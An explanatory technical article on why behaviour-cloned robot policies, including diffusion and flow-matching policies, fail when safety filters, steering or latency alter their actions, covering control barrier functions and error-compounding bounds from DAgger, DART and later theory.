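# Why imitation-learned robot policies fail when their actions are altered at deployment

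## How imitation policies act, and how their actions get altered

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. A person steers the robot through a task tens or hundreds of times, usually by remote control, and a neural network learns from the recordings to map what the robot observes to the actions it takes. Roboticists call this mapping a policy. Robots trained this way can fold laundry, pack eggs into a carton and take a block out of a person's moving hand.

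A robot does not always execute the action its policy chose. A safety filter may redirect a movement that would end in a collision. A user who wants the robot to favour one object over another may bias the policy's output toward it. A slow network connection may deliver the command a tenth of a second late. In each case, the altered action may take the robot to a position that the demonstrations never covered. The policy's next actions can be poor there, and the task can fail, even when the alteration was small or made for a good reason.

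### From demonstrations to movements

Most of these policies come from behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning applied to robot recordings. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give the standard form. Each demonstration is a sequence of observations and actions. Behaviour cloning cuts the sequences into pairs, an observation o with the action a that the demonstrator took at that moment, and fits the policy π so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible:

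maximise Σ log π(a | o), summed over all recorded pairs.

An imitation policy learns to predict actions from observations in the same way that an image classifier learns to label photographs. The observation usually consists of camera images and the robot's joint angles. The action is a short displacement of the gripper or a change in joint angles, together with how far the gripper should open. The training objective has no term for whether the task succeeded or what happens after the action.

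At deployment, the robot repeatedly observes, computes and moves. Modern policies compute an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before taking a new observation. Between observations it runs open-loop, so nothing the cameras record affects its movement. Executing several actions from one chunk keeps the movement consistent, but executing too many makes the robot slow to react. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off and found that executing eight steps worked best on most of its tasks. On Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated household tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that policies that executed chunks succeeded 89.2% of the time, against 68.9% for policies that recomputed a single action at every step.

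A generative policy samples its actions from a learned distribution, partly because people solve the same problem in different ways. In one of Chi and colleagues' test tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on the left or the right. Both routes work, but a policy that samples each action separately can alternate between them and jitter. A diffusion policy commits to one route by producing the whole chunk of actions together. It starts with a random number for every entry in the chunk. A network uses these numbers and the current observation to estimate the noise in the chunk, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. This repeats until a clean sequence of movements remains. Training adds noise of a known size to a demonstrated chunk and penalises the network for the squared error in its estimate of that noise. Chi and colleagues used 100 denoising steps in training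 and 10 when running the robot, which took a tenth of a second.

They also solve a simple case by hand, in which the demonstrator follows a linear rule a = −K·s, where s is the state and K is a fixed matrix. The best possible noise estimate is then (a + K·s)/σ, where a is now the current noisy action and σ is the noise level. This estimate is the difference between the noisy action and the action the demonstrator would have taken, divided by σ, so subtracting it repeatedly brings the noisy action to the demonstrator's.

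*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It blends a demonstrated chunk with random noise in varying proportions and trains a network to output the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To act, the program starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the network's current output.

π0 is also a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It begins as a vision-language model with three billion parameters, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, and Black and colleagues attach a smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", that does the flow matching. They trained the combination on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Earlier VLAs chopped each movement into discrete tokens and predicted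 these like words; more recent ones mostly generate continuous actions by diffusion or flow matching, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026). π0 produces 50 actions at a time. On robots that take 50 commands a second it executes 25 of them, half a second of movement, before it computes the next chunk.

### Where the training stops helping

The training objective has one term for each recorded pair, so it has none for an observation unlike any in the recordings. Two networks can therefore fit the demonstrations equally well and still output quite different actions in such a situation, called an out-of-distribution state. The denoising procedure still turns noise into a chunk of actions there, and nothing in the output indicates that these actions are unreliable. This would do no harm in the hand-solved example above, because a linear rule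 fitted in one region is correct everywhere, but the same is not guaranteed for a network that reads camera images.

The distance a policy can stray from its demonstrations before it fails depends on the network and the recordings. Using skilled demonstrators can reduce that distance. Black and colleagues argue that training only on high-quality data does not teach a model to recover from mistakes, because such data contain hardly any. They therefore train first on a broad mixture of data and then on a smaller, cleaner set, so that the model retains corrections it can use when it makes a mistake. They present this as an intuition behind their training recipe, but it suggests that two policies with the same success rate in undisturbed conditions may perform quite differently when disturbed.

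A policy's own prediction errors can take a robot out of the demonstrated states without any outside disturbance. Lazzati and colleagues describe a simulated task in which the robot opens a drawer. The human demonstrators reach the handle, pause for several time steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pull. The picture hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current picture cannot tell how long the pause has lasted. It learns to either wait or move, each with some probability. In the test runs, this led the robot away from the demonstrators' behaviour and into out-of-distribution states. The classical theory is about how errors of this kind grow with the horizon, the number of time steps in a task.

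Better training can reduce a policy's prediction error, because the loss measures it, but it doesn't reduce alterations imposed from outside, such as a filter's correction or a network delay. A filter's correction can also be many times larger than a typical prediction error, and it tends to occur at the same place in every attempt, such as next to an obstacle. The policy usually has no input that reports the change. It can only observe the effects in its next observation, and by then the robot may have executed the rest of its action chunk.

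How an altered action affects the rest of the chunk depends on how the actions encode movement. Suppose a filter cuts a 2 cm movement to 1 cm. If the remaining actions are displacements, the gripper stays 1 cm behind the planned path until the next observation. If they are absolute positions, the next command brings it back to the path, provided the filter lets that command through. Chi and colleagues found that their policy worked better with position commands than with velocity commands, and they say one probable reason is that errors build up less. After the next observation, the policy has to act from wherever the robot is, whatever caused the deviation.

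### Three places where actions change

Some alterations, known as inference-time steering, happen inside the sampler, while the policy is still turning noise into a chunk. They change what a trained policy samples to meet a new goal or constraint, without retraining it. At each denoising step, a programmer can nudge the half-finished chunk towards safer or more efficient movements, or force it back into a permitted region. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that nudges do not guarantee that the robot respects a hard limit. When they wrote, methods that do give some guarantee had mostly been too slow for anything but simple systems or planning in advance. Working inside the sampler is attractive because the later denoising steps still act on the modified chunk and may pull it back towards what the demonstrators would have done.

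Other alterations happen between the policy and the motors, after the policy has produced its chunk. Another component replaces, slows or disturbs the commands. Safety filters usually act at this point. Noise also enters here, whether from imperfect hardware or from an experimenter who adds it on purpose.

The third place where actions get altered is timing. A robot can carry out exactly the actions the policy produced, but at the wrong moment. Black and colleagues report that π0 needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a consumer graphics card, and 86 milliseconds when the computer is connected over Wi-Fi. At 50 commands a second, the motors need a new action every 20 milliseconds, so three or four commands are due before the chunk is ready. The full delay is longer because it also includes capturing the image and sending the command.

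Robots usually handle the delay in computing the next chunk in one of two ways. In synchronous execution, as *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) describes it, the robot stands idle or repeats its last action at the end of every chunk until the next one arrives. In asynchronous execution, the policy starts computing the next chunk while the old one is still running. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) treats this as the first requirement of a real-time system, since an action must be available at every time step. However, the robot spends the first few steps after each observation on actions from the older chunk, and the two chunks may not join smoothly. According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), jumps between chunks also occur in synchronous execution, but asynchronous execution makes them worse.

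Acting on an old observation does not necessarily harm performance. When Lazzati and colleagues had a policy choose each action from an observation several steps old, success on Libero-90 was 94.0%, higher than with ordinary chunks. But their policy had learned to predict the action for the later moment. A delay at deployment can cause the robot to execute an action at a different moment from the one it was meant for. Chi and colleagues simulated such delays and saw no loss of performance up to four steps, though delays reduced performance more with velocity commands than with position commands.

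### The safety filter

A safety filter is a module that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a safety constraint. It has to account for more than an action's immediate effect, because actions that violate nothing now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, an arm moving fast towards a wall may be touching nothing but already be unable to stop in time.

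A control barrier function (CBF) deals with this by limiting how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition. Let x be the physical state of the robot, and let h(x) be a smooth function that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For collision avoidance, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the clearance the robot must keep. The function h is a CBF if in every state the robot has some action available for which

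dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

The constant α sets how fast the robot may approach the obstacle (the general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh). Far from the obstacle, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so almost any movement satisfies the inequality. At the boundary it is zero, so the robot may not move any closer. If the robot always approaches as fast as the inequality allows, its margin at time t is h(0)·e^(−αt), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues state the general theorem that, under mild smoothness conditions, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there if its controller always satisfies the inequality.

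Many actions may satisfy the condition, and the filter takes the one closest to what the policy proposed. If a is the proposed action and u the action the robot will execute, the filter solves at each time step

minimise ½‖u − a‖² over u, subject to dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve in under a millisecond for a robot arm. When the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

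Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from an obstacle and α is 1 per second. The policy proposes approaching at 20 cm/s, so h would fall at 20 cm/s. The condition allows h to fall at no more than 1 × 10 = 10 cm/s, so the nearest permitted action is to approach at 10 cm/s. At a distance of 5 cm, the limit is 5 cm/s.

In two dimensions, the filter can change the robot's direction as well as its speed. *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2020) gives the program's solution explicitly. For a robot whose velocity is under direct control, the correction acts only along the line to the obstacle. Suppose the policy proposes 20 cm/s towards the obstacle and 15 cm/s sideways, and the filter cuts the forward speed to 10 cm/s but leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot's heading shifts from 37 to 56 degrees away from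 the obstacle's direction. Braking to 10 cm/s forwards and 7.5 cm/s sideways would also meet the condition and keep the robot on its original line, but the program selects the smallest change in velocity, which is 10 cm/s for bending the path and 12.5 cm/s for braking.

The correction is "minimal" only in that the program minimises the change to the current action. The program does not take the demonstrations into account, so a small correction can still start a path that no demonstrator took.

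That hardly matters with a conventional controller. Singletary and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a robot that drove towards its goal with two obstacles near its path, and it arrived safely at every setting of α they tried. The driving rule was a formula that gives a sensible velocity at every point of the plane, so it still directed the robot to the goal wherever the filter pushed it. A cloned policy gives reliable directions only near the demonstrated states, and Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give this as the reason filtered policies fail.

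A safety filter can make a robot fail its task even when the controller alone would reach the goal from any starting point. If the robot heads straight at an obstacle, there is no sideways motion for the filter to preserve, so the robot slows down and stalls in front of it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses the unwanted resting points and endless loops that a filter can add to such controllers. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that some of these resting points attract the robot from nearby. A stall can therefore come from the filter rather than from the policy meeting an unfamiliar state, and experiments on filtered policies have to distinguish the two.

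### Success and safe success

The usual measure of a policy is its success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task before time runs out. Some experimenters also score partial progress. Black and colleagues, for instance, give one point for each of twelve objects that the robot clears from a table into the right place. The safe success rate counts only episodes in which the robot completes the task without a safety violation.

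The plain success rate and the safe success rate can differ greatly. In experiments beside a moving person or a model of a face, Römer and colleagues found that policies without a filter completed 79% of the trials, but none of them safely. Almost any filter looks like an improvement over a safe success rate of zero. Comparing plain success rates with and without the filter better shows how much the filter reduces the policy's ability to complete the task.

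Even the plain success rate depends on how the experimenters treat collisions. A robot that knocks over a bottle and then puts the sponge in the basket has completed its task, unless the experimenters end the episode at the first contact or the bottle was part of the task. Not every contact is a violation, either. Römer and colleagues use two rules from an industrial standard. One forbids the robot to touch a person while it is moving. The other allows contact if the impact energy stays below the threshold for pain and injury, and a robot that feeds someone with a fork could not work under a stricter rule.

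## Early driving networks and the quadratic error bound

Roboticists ran into out-of-distribution states long before they had diffusion policies. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. Its main input was a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, and its output was a row of units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. His paper *ALVINN* describes training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on a human driver, but he warned that, besides examples of accurate driving, the network would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake.

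The later version did learn from a person at the wheel, in under five minutes, and the expected difficulty appeared. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings never pair a view from too far left with the steering that brings the van back. The network needs that pairing because it will occasionally stray when it drives by itself.

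In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau rejects having the driver swerve on purpose to teach the network how to return to the road, for two reasons. Someone would have to switch the learning off during each swerve away from the centre, or the network would learn to leave the road too. The driver would also have to swerve in many different settings, which takes time and is dangerous in traffic.

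He made up the missing examples instead. From each camera image, software computed 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van stood up to 0.6 metres to one side and pointed up to 6 degrees off. This works because the camera's position is known and the road is nearly flat. Each new image also needed a steering direction. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point a distance l ahead, and chose the arc that would bring the displaced van to the same point. If driving straight on would miss that point by a distance d, the arc has the radius

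r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

For a target 20 metres ahead and a van half a metre off its line, r is about 400 metres, a gentle curve back.

Because the invented images shift the view, they include a strip of ground that the camera never recorded. The first method of filling this strip smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear indicated the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it and drove badly on real roads, where there was no smear. A better way of filling the strip cut the average steering error on 100 test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

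Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 metres of bicycle path. The first, trained without shifted images, soon drove off the right-hand side. The second, trained with them, stayed on the path, on average 28.9 cm right of centre with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. The third also kept a varied stock of older examples, and its figures were 2.7 cm and 14.8 cm. The test does not isolate the value of recovery examples, because the training stretch ended in a long right turn and Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to overlearning that turn.

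Shifted images also cover only the deviations the programmer thought of. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run contained few or no passing cars, and a rare event like this could make the driving erratic.

### One mistake and the steps after it

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage such gaps can do. Suppose an episode has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the vehicle is off the road. Let J(π) be the expected total cost when the policy π drives, and J(π\*) the cost when the demonstrator does. The cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's with probability ε, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. A test on held-out demonstrations would measure this ε. The bound is

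J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

It can be derived by following the policy up to its first mistake.

1. Until then the policy has taken the demonstrator's actions, so it is in states that the demonstrator visits. If ε_t is the chance of a mistake at step t in those states, the first mistake comes at step t with a probability of at most ε_t.
2. After the mistake, nothing is known about the policy's behaviour. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every step from t to the end, which is T − t + 1 steps and never more than T.
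3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T times the sum of all the ε_t. Their average is ε, so their sum is Tε, and the product is T²ε.

One factor of T counts the opportunities to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

An episode of T = 200 steps lasts four seconds on a robot that receives 50 commands a second. On the demonstrator's states, a policy with ε = 0.001 agrees with the demonstrator 99.9% of the time and would make an average of 0.2 mistakes per episode. The bound on its extra cost is 200² × 0.001 = 40, out of a maximum of 200. For an episode twice as long, the bound is 160 out of 400. At 1,000 steps, it equals the maximum and no longer limits the cost.

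A policy reaches the bound if it makes all its errors at the first step and never recovers. An average error of 0.001 over 200 steps allows a 20% chance of error at step one. One episode in five then goes wrong for all 200 steps, an average of 40 steps per episode. If the same errors are spread evenly over the episode, the sum in step 3 is about 20. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes an exact formula for a sequence-prediction problem in which each output depends on the previous one. With these values, the formula gives about 18 mistakes, roughly 90 times the 0.2 expected from the error rate alone.

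Many tasks are more forgiving. Ross and colleagues express this with a number u. Let the policy take one action in any state it visits, and let the demonstrator take over from there. The number u is the most that this single action can add to the total cost. If the policy errs with probability ε on the states that it visits itself, then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε.

In the proof, the demonstrator first controls the whole episode, and the policy then takes over one step at a time. Each handover adds cost only where the two disagree, and it then adds at most u. With T handovers and an average chance of disagreement of ε, the total added cost is at most uTε. If the demonstrator can repair any single error at a cost of 5, the bound in the example is 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1 instead of 40. If one wrong action is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

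### Training on the learner's own states

The bound with u requires a low error rate on the policy's own states, and behaviour cloning measures errors only on the demonstrator's. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to close this gap:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The current policy runs, and the demonstrator labels every state it visits with the action that would have been right there.
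3. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

In step 2 the demonstrator may also take some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks from round to round.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy in the class, measured on all the states collected. This bound grows nearly linearly with T when u is small. The guarantee assumes unlimited runs in each round; with a limited number, the proof needs on the order of u²T² rounds. It also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which the linear models in the experiments have and deep networks generally lack. Finally, ε_N is small only if some policy in the class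 can imitate the demonstrator on all those states.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart around a track that floats in space, so any large error ends in a fall. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes several policies at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds, each with one lap of about 1,000 examples, DAgger produced a policy that never fell.

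In Super Mario Bros. the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner labelled those states and later policies learned to jump free. The best version averaged 3,030 units per stage, out of a full length of about 4,200 to 4,300. In that version the planner took half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Without this help the average was 2,980, possibly because so much of the early data came from Mario stuck in the same spot.

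The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where earlier outputs barely affect later inputs because the guess for the previous letter is only a small part of the information about the next one. DAgger raised the share of correct letters from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### Noise during the demonstrations

In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) object to DAgger because labelling another driver's states is tedious for the demonstrator, a half-trained policy can take a real robot into dangerous states, and retraining after every round is slow. They instead have a person steer the robot while a program adds random noise to each command before the robot executes it. The robot drifts, the person corrects it, and the recording pairs the drifted state with the command the person intended. The executed action differs from the chosen one, as it does under a safety filter, but here a person is present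 to show the right response.

The noise should be about as large as the errors the final policy will make, which nobody knows in advance. DART therefore trains a provisional policy on a few demonstrations and measures how far its actions differ from the demonstrator's. It gives the noise the same pattern across the action's dimensions as these differences, then scales it to the error expected from the final policy.

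Laskey and colleagues had four people teach a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 49% of the trials. DART succeeded in 79% with noise scaled to three times the measured error and in 72% with noise scaled to six times, perhaps because the stronger noise made the robot too hard to steer.

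DART matched DAgger in four simulated walking tasks with a trained network as the demonstrator. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the demonstrator. Tuning the noise mattered, because noise of a fixed size in every direction worked poorly and led to unsafe policies.

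The theory behind DART is less informative than these results. Laskey and colleagues prove that noise reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution of episodes and the policy's. Without noise, the divergence is infinite if the policy ever does something that a deterministic demonstrator never does. With Gaussian noise, it is finite. Any finite divergence is smaller than an infinite one, so this comparison does not show how much the noise helps. If the policy can match the demonstrator exactly and has enough data, noise brings no improvement.

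### When the horizon drops out of the bound

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for DAgger and similar methods over plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is smaller than it had seemed. They analysed behaviour cloning with the usual log π(a | o) objective, known as the logarithmic loss. In their notation J is a reward, so higher is better. For n demonstrations and a finite class Π of candidate policies, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

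J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward an episode can bring. The horizon does not appear. Suppose a task pays 1 for completion, the class contains a million policies, and there are 1,000 demonstrations. With δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.14, so the policy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 200 steps or 2,000.

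The proof bounds the chance that the policy and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in an episode. This chance is the same whichever of them controls the robot, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. A disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most R. Training with the logarithmic loss fits the probability of complete demonstrations, which limits the chance of a disagreement in an episode to the order of log|Π|/n. The older analysis limits only the average error per step to that order, which allows T times as many errors in an episode.

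The cost of a mistake is therefore no lower than in Ross and Bagnell's argument, since both give up the rest of the episode after the first one. The improvement is that long episodes need not contain more mistakes than short ones. It depends on several conditions:

- The class must contain the demonstrator's policy. Lazzati and colleagues' drawer task breaks it, because the demonstrators' timing depends on more than the current picture.
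- The same network must act at every step. If each step has its own separately trained policy, log|Π| grows with T and the horizon returns.
- The total reward must not grow with the horizon. If every step can earn 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly.
- The demonstrator must be deterministic for the bound to shrink as 1/n. With a demonstrator who varies, it generally shrinks only as 1/√n, and with a reward at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T².

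Foster and colleagues varied the episode length in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the gap between policy and demonstrator did not widen as episodes got longer. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably easier to represent than people. They also prove that, under the first two conditions, interactive training has no general advantage over behaviour cloning, though it may still help where those conditions fail. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies interactive methods for learners that cannot represent the demonstrator, and still identifies the mismatch between the states the demonstrator visits and those the learner visits as the weakness of offline training.

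These arguments also use a binary measure of error, in which each action is either right or wrong. But a continuous motor command almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly, and small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### When another module chooses some of the actions

All these guarantees assume that the robot executes the policy's own actions. Ross and colleagues, for example, define the states at step t as those the robot reaches when the policy has acted at every earlier step. With a safety filter, the policy and the filter together determine the movement, so the theorems apply to the combination and not to the policy alone. The theorems do not address modules that alter actions, so what follows is an inference from them.

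A policy that imitates the demonstrator perfectly in every demonstrated state has ε = 0 and, without interference, performs exactly as well as the demonstrator. If a filter changes one action in each 200-step episode, always at the same point on the demonstrated path, the combination of policy and filter differs from the demonstrator in one step out of 200. The error rate is then 0.005, and T²ε becomes 200² × 0.005 = 200. This is the maximum possible cost, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, although the network is unchanged. The bound for the logarithmic loss also allows the loss of the entire reward R, because the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the episode is now 1. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because the policy already imitates them perfectly.

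Even when the guarantee is empty, the policy may happen to act well in the new states. Under the bound with u, each altered action loses at most u steps if the policy takes the demonstrator's action in the states that follow. With u = 5, one alteration loses no more than 5 of the 200 steps. For the harm to stay this small, the policy must have learned what to do in the states where the alteration leaves it, and the task must be recoverable from there. Even then, a filter that blocks the demonstrator's own route may alter one action after another, and the losses add up.

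The early remedies would prepare a policy for a filter to different degrees. Training on shifted images or noisy demonstrations prepares it for displacements from any cause, but only up to a certain size. For example, Pomerleau's van would stay within the range of its training images if a gust of wind pushed it half a metre sideways, but not if the gust pushed it two metres. DART matches its noise to the policy's own errors, so it may not prepare the policy for a filter's larger corrections. In DAgger, the demonstrator labels the states the robot reaches during data collection. These include the states that follow the filter's corrections if the filter is on during collection, but may not if it is off.

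## Continuous actions and exponential error growth

The bounds in the previous section treat an action as correct only if it equals the demonstrator's, which a real-valued motor command almost never does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the demonstrator's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, and the function's slope never exceeds 1. A learning algorithm can estimate this function to within about 1/n from n exact samples, but the estimate still misses the exact value almost everywhere. The expected rate of mismatches, ε, is therefore 1 however large n is, and the T²ε bound gives no guarantee for an episode of any length.

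The horizon-free guarantee for the logarithmic loss has the same weakness. Foster and colleagues derive it from a bound on the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. Two deterministic policies whose commands differ even slightly do not overlap at all, so their distance is maximal. Rounding every command to a grid would make exact matches possible again but introduce rounding errors, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors of this size can grow exponentially with the horizon.

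A useful theory for robots therefore has to measure how far off an action is and track how that error changes over the rest of the episode.

### How a deviation shrinks or grows

Let x_t be the state at step t, u_t the action, and f the rule that produces the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). Simchowitz and colleagues call a system exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

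‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u_k − u′_k‖, summed over k = 1 to t.

The first term on the right is the effect of starting in different places, and the sum is the effect of acting differently at each step k. Both effects fade by a factor of ρ per step. If the inequality holds for fixed sequences of actions, the system is open-loop stable. If it holds while a policy chooses the actions, with u and u′ as disturbances added to those choices, the loop formed by the policy and robot is stable.

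Suppose a gripper should follow a straight path, and x is its sideways distance from the path in centimetres. Without any correction, x shrinks to 95% of its value at each step. The demonstrator steers back by a further 0.05x, so under the demonstrator's control, x shrinks to 90% of its value at each step. If a safety filter pushes the gripper 1 cm off the path once, the deviation after 50 steps is 0.9^50 cm, or about 0.005 cm.

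Suppose the learned policy instead steers away from the path by 0.10x. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.05, so after 50 steps the same push has grown to about 11.5 cm. On the path, x is zero, so the demonstrator and the learned policy both command no sideways movement. If the recordings never leave the path, the learned policy fits them perfectly.

Repeated alterations widen the gap between the two loops. If the filter adds a 1 cm push to the same side at every step, the deviation levels off at 10 cm in the demonstrator's loop but passes two metres by step 50 in the learned loop.

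Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the learned loop is stable, the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the training error summed over the episode, where L is the maximum rate at which the policy's action changes with the state. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the factor is 30 however long the episode is. But behaviour cloning does not check that the learned loop is stable, and recordings alone may not contain enough information to check it.

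### Two robots with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues assume conditions that look favourable. The robot is stable both in open loop and when the demonstrator controls it. The demonstrator is deterministic, and both its actions and the robot's motion vary smoothly with the state. The learning algorithm receives n demonstrations of H steps each (H is the horizon, written T in the previous section). It is not given f, and it cannot try anything on the robot or collect more data.

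Their main result concerns what they call simple policies. Such a policy looks only at the current state, its average action changes smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds is the same everywhere. A smooth network fitted by least-squares regression is simple, with or without Gaussian noise on top. For a certain family of problems, there is an algorithm that brings the training error down to about ε_n, a quantity that shrinks as n grows. Yet for every algorithm that returns simple policies, some problem in the family has an extra cost of at least a constant times

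min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(M·L²)},

where M limits how sharply the policy's average action may curve.

Over 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,300. The factor doubles roughly every 14 steps, so if ε_n shrinks as 1/n, a task that is 14 steps longer needs twice as many demonstrations to keep the bound the same. The growth stops at 1/(M·L²), which is lower for policies that can change their action more abruptly. The result restricts only the kind of policy the learning algorithm produces, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning that knows the cost function. A related theorem shows that errors of this size occur with a probability that does not shrink as n or H grows, so they are not confined to a few rare episodes.

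The core of the proof is a pair of two-dimensional robots. The construction has an adjustable parameter, and one choice of it gives these numbers:

- Robot A: next x₁ = 1.25x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁, and next x₂ = −0.375x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u₂.
- Robot B: next x₁ = −0.9375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁, and next x₂ = 0.5x₂ + u₂.

Without control, both robots settle to zero. In robot A, x₁ would grow on its own, but its coupling with x₂ holds it back. Each robot has its own demonstrator, who brings x₁ to zero in one step, using u₁ = −1.25x₁ − 0.375x₂ for A and u₁ = 0.9375x₁ − 0.375x₂ for B. The demonstrations start with x₁ = 0, where the two rules agree. In both sets of recordings, u₁ is −0.375x₂ and x₂ halves at every step, so nobody could tell from the recordings which robot is which.

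Near zero, a smooth policy that copies the recordings must have the form u₁ = a·x₁ − 0.375x₂, where the recordings do not determine the number a. The term −0.375x₂ cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁, including the coupling that kept robot A stable. From then on, each step multiplies x₁ by a + 1.25 on robot A and by a − 0.9375 on robot B. A deviation shrinks only if its factor lies between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide and the factors are 2.1875 apart, so for any choice of a, at least one robot is unstable and its deviation grows by at least 9% per step.

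A policy that did nothing would keep both robots stable, but it would not imitate the demonstrators, who do act. A policy could also imitate them only loosely, and the 1/(M·L²) term measures the penalty for doing so.

An initial error must still occur before it can grow. In the full construction, half of the demonstrations start in another region, where the correct action is an unknown curved function. From there, the demonstrator lands exactly on x₁ = 0, but the policy misses by about ε_n, and no recording shows how to correct the miss. The argument requires that the algorithm not know f, because otherwise it could rule out every policy that makes the real robot unstable.

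The theorem is about the policy's own errors, but deviations grow the same way whatever their cause. If a filter pushes the robot sideways by a distance δ, the deviation grows from δ instead of ε_n. More demonstrations reduce ε_n but not δ, so in this construction even a policy with no training error could turn a small push into a large deviation.

### Unstable robots and varied demonstrations

Some robots fall over without active control. For such systems, which only the demonstrator keeps stable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on error proportional to min{2^H·ε_n, 1}. Below the cap, every ten steps multiply the bound by 1,024. It applies to every kind of policy, regardless of smoothness, randomness or memory of past states. The construction needs a state with many dimensions, about 48 for an episode of 200 steps, so it does not show that every unstable machine behaves this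 way. In one dimension, a policy can avoid the growth.

Better data can prevent exponential error growth even when the robot is unstable by itself. This requires that the demonstrator's loop is stable and that, at every step after the start, the demonstrated states are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin path. Simchowitz and colleagues show that under these conditions, the performance gap between the demonstrator and plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy grows in proportion to H, not exponentially. If two smooth policies agree on average over a small neighbourhood, they cannot differ much anywhere in it, so the cloned policy must have learned roughly the right corrections.

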